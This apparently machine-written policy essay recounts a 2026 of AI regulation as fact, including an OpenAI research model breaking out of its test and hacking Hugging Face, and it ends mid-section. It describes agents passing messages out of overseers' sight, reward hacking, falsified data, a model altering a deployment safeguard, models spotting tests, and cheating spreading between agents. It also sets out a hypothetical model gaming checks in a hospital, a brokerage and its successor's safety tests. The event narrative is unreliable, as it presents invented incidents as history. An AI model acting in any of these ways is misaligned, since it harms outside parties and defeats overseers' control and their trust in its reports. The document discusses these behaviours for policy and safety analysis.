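An announcement prompted the White House to act. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could repair their software first.

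Nobody had been hurt, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event doesn't require that. However, Anthropic knew before everyone else and chose how to present the news. Mythos was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came with its coding ability. Anthropic introduced it as a model that could reshape cybersecurity and announced a programme for securing software alongside it, so officials learned of the problem and Anthropic's description of it at the same time.

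President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, his White House was preparing to vet new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but canceled the signing that day because he thought the order might endanger America's lead over China. An earlier outline included a request for companies to provide 90 days' access to their models before release. The final version reduced this to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

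Some officials wanted to make the reviews compulsory. David Sacks, a former White House AI chief who still advised the president, kept them voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sacks also pushed for a sentence ruling out mandatory licences.

### What the June order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process:

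1. The agencies build a classified set of tests for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
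4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, which can happen well before its public release. Companies are not required to contact the government before they test or use a model internally. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and prosecutors to prioritize hacking done with AI.

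President Biden's 2023 order used computing power as its threshold, which can be applied without deciding what harm a model might cause. The new test is for one dangerous skill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security. The choice of agencies fits that description, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already had agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, only has to be consulted.

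The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but wouldn't publish it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). That week it brought in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss frontier rules (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

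### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing under its framework, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against misuse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners employed by Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

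Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. A White House official told Politico that officials used the controls as a last resort after spending hours "begging" the company to cooperate.

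The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the power as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The order is an example of conversion, as Hacker's scheme would predict. Nobody had to persuade Congress, and according to S&P Global (2026), an official later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

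Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June. A few days later the department withdrew the controls. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity.

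Other developers noticed, and on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a framework is not really voluntary if companies have seen what happens to one that resists.

That is a reasonable inference from OpenAI's behaviour, but the shutdown is less clear evidence about cybersecurity as a policy image. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since early in the year and had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so the administration may have been reacting to a dangerous skill, to a company it distrusted, or to both.

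### Two emergencies in October

On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, and nobody had reported mass attacks. The June order's clearinghouse was meant to coordinate repairs of this kind, and no separate AI rule seems to have followed.

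Later that month, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of the exchange's AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea. Once it was accepted that a hostile government was responsible, the theft was handled through law enforcement and foreign policy, much as one would expect from Stone's account of blame. It too seems to have led to no new rule for AI developers, although it caused far greater losses than anything Mythos is known to have done.

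### Is a cyber threshold already lock-in?

The order covers a narrow kind of danger, but it applies to models wherever people use them, so it isn't sector regulation. A model that can break into a bank can usually break into a hospital too.

How much this matters depends on which models the test selects and what the examiners then check. Suppose four of ten frontier models pass the hacking threshold, and three of the ten deceive their users when a task goes wrong. If two of the deceptive models are among those four, the threshold selects two of the three models that most need attention, which is a reasonable result for a test that doesn't measure deception. This overlap is plausible because models that are good at hacking tend to be good at most things. But if examiners test only for hacking, they may not discover that either model is deceptive.

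There is a decent case for starting with hacking. An attack on test software either works or fails, whereas a model may hide a bad tendency from its examiners. Officials could also act on a cyber threat immediately by patching software.

Some of Arthur's conditions for increasing returns are already visible. The agencies have paid to set up classified tests. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to plan for the 30-day window and warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. Trusted partners get powerful models before their competitors do, so they have a reason to defend the arrangement. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Outsiders therefore have little chance to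 show that the test misses something.

Still, six months is too short for lock-in, and an executive order is a weak way to achieve it. Biden's order covered much more than hacking, and Trump revoked it within 15 months. A president could broaden the present order by signing a new one.

The administration's position has also moved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on September 29. The companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment during training as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to have outside auditors check their controls. The inclusion of alignment suggests that the administration's concerns extend beyond cybersecurity. But the accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Hacking is so far the danger for which federal agencies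 have a classified test and have forced a company to withdraw a model.

Congress could make that difference permanent. When Trump signed the June order, two advocacy groups that want stricter AI rules asked lawmakers to write it into law and make the reviews mandatory. Before Mythos was publicly known, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department review advanced AI systems. If Congress instead copied the cyber threshold into a statute, adding deception or biological weapons later would require new legislation.

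## How did the United States respond when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face?

Seven weeks after President Trump signed the June order on AI and hacking, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and they broke in to look for the answers to the test.

### The break-in

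OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) traces the trouble back to May. During training, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One team at the company saw signs of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers handling it didn't realise what the agents had been doing. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and restarted its hacking tests.

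OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems around the weekend of July 11. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it didn't know which model was responsible, and that it had told law enforcement. The intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI set off an investigation. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents the next day and announced this on July 21.

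A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI reported that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

The break-in did much less harm than the Binance theft three months later. It drew attention because no human attacker was behind it, and people soon disagreed about what had gone wrong.

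### What kind of failure was it?

OpenAI first called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", and there is a good case for treating it as a cybersecurity problem. OpenAI's models had found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. Defenders needed to know this quickly, and they needed better tools. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with an American company's model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work and it had to use a Chinese model instead. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to a version of its own model with fewer restrictions on security work.

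CNAS interpreted the break-in as misalignment because the models had used means that nobody intended. Its best evidence was from two other organizations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. If cheating is that common, fixing one company's test environment leaves most of the problem in place. CNAS wanted more alignment research, mandatory incident reporting that covers internal models, and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

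OpenAI's August account strengthened this reading by naming reward hacking as a main cause. One of the training runs behind the research model had reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, and these attempts had become more common. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI now called the incident a "warning shot". METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

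Security specialists were more inclined to blame OpenAI's precautions. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Much of OpenAI's August account also supports him. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The instructions and controls used with ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test more than a hundredfold. The test was also badly suited to agents that rarely gave up, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

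The misalignment and containment readings can both be right. Suppose OpenAI runs a test 10,000 times, agents try to break out in 5 percent of the runs, and the barriers stop 99 percent of the attempts. The expected number of escapes is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 5.$$

Alignment research is meant to lower the 5 percent, and better containment the 1 percent. Cutting either one a hundredfold would reduce the expected number to 0.05. But this calculation assumes the runs are independent, and these agents shared what they found, so one escape could lead to many. Barriers may also fail more often as models get better at finding flaws, which would make the number of attempts matter more over time.

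Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, was more worried about how the story would affect the law. She argued in *Lawfare* that OpenAI had described its own control failure as proof of how powerful its models were, and that lawmakers who believed in an unstoppable machine would want an off switch. That would not address a company that disabled its safeguards, had no outside oversight or duty to disclose, and faced unclear liability. She argued that a rule requiring one would also be hard to replace later, like the cookie notices that remain on websites even though people know they achieve little. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

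Klonick's strongest point is that these measures would help whichever explanation is right. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in May, officials might have known about it weeks before the break-in. But she also concluded that the evidence showed an ordinary firm cutting corners, and the August account showed more than that. An audit of the test environment alone would have missed what the models were learning in training. The way people described the problem also seems to have limited the remedies they proposed less than she feared, since CNAS accepted the misalignment explanation and still asked for incident reports and oversight of internal models.

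### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the break-in and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as problems the bill addresses. But the posted draft is dated July 13, before either OpenAI or Hugging Face had disclosed anything, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* points out. Lieu and Moran had a solution ready when the problem drew public attention, as Kingdon's model would predict.

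The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

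- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Most violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could go to court within 60 days.

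The best argument for the bill is that the government has already shut down AI models without it, using export controls against Anthropic in June. The bill would at least list the grounds for a shutdown, require a report to Congress and let the company challenge it in court. The main objection is that the Trump administration could use shutdown orders as a political weapon, a fear that The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* attributes to critics.

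### Would the bill have covered the break-in?

All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The break-in happened during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers everything its models did until the test ended.

Homeland Security could reply that the exemption applied only inside the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and nobody had designed a test of Hugging Face's servers. This reading fits the bill's purpose better, since a law on loss of control should cover escapes from tests. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so that phrase doesn't clearly require a controlled environment. The sponsors' release also refers to future incidents "where a deployed AI model goes rogue", and OpenAI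 had never deployed the research model. A court could decide either way, even though the sponsors used this incident to promote the bill.

The bill's definition of loss of control is also difficult to apply because it depends on an unintended goal. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had told them to pass, but they used a method it had not intended. Reward hacking typically works this way, so a company's lawyers could argue that much of it falls outside the definition. The bill's examples help close this gap because they include a system that alters safety restrictions without permission. Some agents had also drifted from their own tasks to gathering access for the group.

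It is also unclear whether the research model would count. A company is covered only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If that phrase refers to a single model, neither model qualifies, because the research model had no customers and GPT-5.6 Sol was not on sale in 2025. If it refers to all of a company's large systems, OpenAI qualifies easily.

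Even with a clear definition, the switch wouldn't have helped in July, because OpenAI stopped the tests itself once it understood what was happening, and nobody would have known to order a shutdown before then. The duty to report could have mattered more. The bill might have applied more clearly to the early signs than to the break-in, because the message board and the unauthorised internet access first appeared during training, which is not obviously "testing". If they had counted as a covered incident when a team noticed them in late May, OpenAI would have had to report them by about mid-June.

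According to *AI Kill Switch Act*, by the legislative tracker PRIA, the bill had 12 cosponsors by October 23, including Moran and one other Republican, but was still in committee. Lieu had also promised a stricter bill on what companies must do before they release a model.

### The FRONTIER Act and its predecessor

A broader bill arrived in the House on the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes this bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsors and Democrat Lori Trahan supports. Its supporters want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

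Most of it came from a much longer proposal, the Great American AI Act, published as a discussion draft in early June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office covers a wide range of topics, including audits of AI developers, job retraining and the cooling of data centres. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had approved a separate bill on CAISI in June. Congress was therefore already working on general rules for AI developers before the break-in.

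The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Its duties increase with the developer's size.

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report serious safety incidents, and publish information about each new model |
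| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it follows the plan |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside organisation assess, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough |

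A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of such risks from models they use only internally.

The break-in fits the FRONTIER Act better than the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act requires a report when control of a frontier model is lost, even in a test, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The bill also requires a report when a model deceives its developers, except in tests "designed to elicit such behavior". Similar wording would largely fix the Kill Switch Act's exemption, because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of other companies. However, the FRONTIER Act's list of definitions doesn't explain what "loss of control" means.

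The text dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The break-in may have prompted the shorter deadline, but the date alone can't show that. It more clearly influenced a later proposal. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face break-in.

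The House moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The Senate and the question of liability

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill in September 2025, ten months before the break-in. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a release from Hawley's office, says that developers of advanced AI would have to give the Energy Department information about their systems before deploying them. The department would track risks including loss of control and damage to civil liberties and jobs. The bill is not limited to a particular incident or sector.

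After the break-in, Hawley opened an inquiry and held a hearing on September 30 in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia and Census, an unlikely venue for AI policy but one that he chairs. The witnesses came from METR, two other AI safety organisations, an industrial cybersecurity company and a law school, so senators heard about misalignment as well as hacking.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee did not split strictly along party lines. Hawley, a Republican, called AI agents "a product" whose makers should pay if reckless design causes serious harm. Most of the other Republicans warned against falling behind China, though Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recommended placing evaluators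 inside companies while they develop models and use them internally, which is when this incident began.

Around the time of the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had described the plan as holding developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly.

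Unlike a list of technical rules, liability would make developers think about dangers that no regulator had foreseen. It could also cover internal models, provided they harmed somebody outside the company. But a victim who must prove recklessness has to show what people at the company knew and ignored. After the July break-in, the unheeded signs from May would be useful evidence. A company that had taken every normal precaution might escape liability even if training had given its model a dangerous tendency. Paul Ohm, the law professor at the hearing, recommended strict liability, which would make developers pay without proof of fault. He also warned that hacking laws often require intent, which is hard to apply to software.

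In September, House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, meant to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop agents inside their own networks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks between senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune on an AI safety bill, which people who knew about the talks considered the most realistic attempt at a law before the November elections. Although the break-in had happened only two months earlier, they said the main motive for the talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

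### The White House

The administration's first public reaction was mild. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news report on the website of Lieu's office, says Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was watching the situation. No order like the one against Anthropic in June seems to have become public, even though OpenAI's models had broken into a real company. OpenAI had already restricted access to the research model and paused some of its training, which may have made an order look unnecessary. The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 offered little help, and CNAS asked the White House to extend them to internal models.

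By late September, companies had disclosed more cases in which their models hacked outsiders, including government websites. On September 29, Trump met industry executives and announced the voluntary accord described earlier. The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said at the next day's hearing that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

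On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting Clayton in charge placed AI in a national security setting. The force could take a broad view of misalignment, but intelligence officials tend to work in secret.

### Sector-bound, general or mixed?

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Who would act | What it covers | Status |
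|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal evaluation bill | September 2025 | Energy Department | Advanced AI systems | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Mainly Commerce Department | AI developers, jobs and research | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of July 13 | Homeland Security | Expensive models from large companies | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23 | Commerce Department | Frontier developers | Not law |
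| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 9 | Businesses and federal agencies | Agents in their own networks | Not law |
| Hawley and Murphy liability bill | About October 1 | Courts | Hacking by AI agents | Not law |
| Industry accord | September 29 | Six AI companies | Their own models | Signed, but voluntary |
| Executive order on "super intelligence" | September 29 | Executive branch | Advanced AI | Presidential action, not a statute |
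| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Director of national intelligence | Advanced AI | Announced |

Most of the major US proposals would apply to AI models or developers in any sector, but the incident's connection with hacking affected who would be in charge and, in some bills, what the rules covered. Suppose a model deceives doctors about the results of a drug trial without breaking into anything. The Hawley and Murphy bill, as its sponsors described it, wouldn't apply. The FRONTIER Act might, and so might the Kill Switch Act if the model pursued an unintended goal or hid what it was doing. But under the Kill Switch Act, officials from a cybersecurity agency would judge the case.

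This is some evidence against the claim that the first incident's sector determines the kind of rule, but it is limited because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both AI companies. Rules for their industry are almost by definition rules for AI. Hugging Face also has no special regulator comparable to those for medicines or cars, so no sector agency could treat the break-in as an ordinary part of its work. If the same models had broken into a hospital, health officials would already have had powers to act and a way to describe the problem.

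Bills that lawmakers had already drafted explain more of the response than the sector of the incident does. The evaluation bill, the kill switch draft and most of the FRONTIER Act existed before the public knew about the break-in. Their sponsors worked through whichever committee or department suited the proposal. House Democrats also considered creating a single committee on AI if they won the House in November, but LaCasse notes that Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI might resist, which is the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that King described.

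The response also fits Stone's account of blame. People disagreed about whether OpenAI had built a dangerous model or a poor test environment, but under both explanations the developer was responsible, and most of the bills focused on developers.

The break-in has therefore increased the number of proposals more than it has changed the law, much like the mass shootings that Luca and colleagues studied. Five months is not long, since even the long-debated Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. So far, Congress has not passed a narrow law that could get in the way of a general one, but it has not required anyone to report future incidents either.

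## What would sector rules miss about misalignment, and what do they do well?

If a model like those that broke into Hugging Face had first done harm in a hospital or a car, an existing regulator would have dealt with it. A hypothetical general-purpose model, used in four workplaces, illustrates what that regulator could fix. In training, the model learned that when a task is hard, passing the check without doing the work earns the same reward as doing it. Its developer doesn't know that it learned this.

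### One model in four workplaces

A hospital uses the model to prepare discharge records. The records software won't close a file until someone ticks a box confirming that they have compared the patient's old and new prescriptions, and the model ticks it without comparing them. Several patients go home with drugs that are unsafe to combine. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep accurate records, so health inspectors who found the false entries could demand a plan of correction, which might require a pharmacist to sign every comparison. The Food and Drug Administration might have no role, because in 2016 Congress excluded much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device.

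A broker uses the model to keep a trading desk within its risk limit. When a position would exceed the limit, the model records it in a category that gets less weight in the risk calculation. The Market Access Rule may not catch this, since each order looks normal. But brokers must also keep accurate books and supervise whoever keeps them. After a large loss, the SEC or FINRA could fine the broker, order it to correct its books, and restrict what the model may do.

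A carmaker uses the model to write braking software, which must pass several thousand simulated emergencies. The model writes code that handles those emergencies and few others. NHTSA would see crashes, then a pattern in them, and could order a recall. The carmaker would replace the braking code, but the recall wouldn't cover the model that wrote it, because the model isn't part of the car.

The developer, meanwhile, uses the model to run safety tests on the model's successor. Some tests keep failing, so the model edits the script that counts failures. Nobody outside the company is hurt, and no sector regulator has a reason to investigate. California's SB 53 might require a report, but lawyers could dispute for months whether the deception was serious enough to count. The state can seek penalties for a missing report, but the law doesn't let it order the developer to retrain the model.

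| Workplace | What officials see | Rule | Likely order | Does it reach the shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | False entries, injured patients | Accurate medical records | A pharmacist signs each comparison | No |
| Trading desk | Misstated positions | Accurate books, supervision | Fine, corrected books, limits on the model | No |
| Vehicle software | Similar crashes | Vehicle safety law | Recall | No, only the code it wrote |
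| AI company | Nothing, unless the company reports it | SB 53, if the risk is serious enough | Perhaps a penalty for not reporting | Only if the developer chooses to retrain it |

The three sector orders are sensible and would probably prevent further injuries and losses of the same kind. The developer might also hear about the problems from its customers, but as separate problems with records, accounting and braking. Suppose each regulator opens a wider inquiry after ten similar cases in a year, and each sees four. Nobody opens an inquiry, even though there have been twelve cases. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect information to be scattered in this way, because many companies and users may each know about part of an AI incident.

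### Where the blind spots are

The cause of a failure in one sector may lie in training data from another. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code.

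Other teams produced similar effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and material on car maintenance. So in principle, a company that trains a model on bad advice about cars could make it give dangerous advice about drugs. But the researchers made these datasets bad on purpose, and most of the data came from other AI models. The 20 percent figure also comes from a small set of selected questions, so it doesn't measure how often commercial products misbehave.

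Cheating can carry over in the same way. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained one of Meta's Llama models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so almost every time. It also scored worse on a range of other misalignment tests. In one of these, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague for a compliance violation to get its own trading programme expanded.

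Jose and Stastny then compared two remedies. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case kept its misalignment about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat. Teaching it the same idea beforehand, through some 56,000 invented documents, made it speak more favourably of cheating, as intended. But it also became more misaligned than without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 instead of 0.25 to 0.36. This was a small experiment on one model, but only those who train a model can apply the remedy that worked, and a financial regulator who found the framed colleague would have no reason to think of it.

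Regulators also rely on tests, which are informative only if a product behaves the same way afterwards. In 2015 American officials accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. People wrote that software deliberately, but frontier models can often recognise a test without being designed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

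It is less clear how much models' behaviour changes when they notice they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour.

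Good test results can be hard to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41 percent of samples, and in 51 percent at its highest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo specialises in such tests and could read the model's reasoning. A hospital inspector without those advantages would find the results much harder to judge.

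The system card also gives a rare view of internal deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or 0.063 percent, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for Sol. In one case, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from an unreviewed branch, and Astra altered the safeguard that blocked this. At the same rate, a company that ran a million such tasks would get about 630 flags. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's internal work with software tools and has staff on call to stop it. A health, financial or vehicle regulator would normally have no right to see these figures.

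Regulators usually examine one company's system at a time, which is a weakness if agents learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. On one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate cheat and the system accept the result.

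Catching cheats only partly stopped cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's records also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If a hospital's agents exchanged work with those of insurers and pharmacies, a health regulator might correct the hospital's agents after cheating had already spread to the others.

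The experiments also give reasons for caution. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. A regulator can also handle some interactions within its own sector. For example, circuit breakers halt trading in a stock no matter whose programs are selling.

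### The case for regulating by sector

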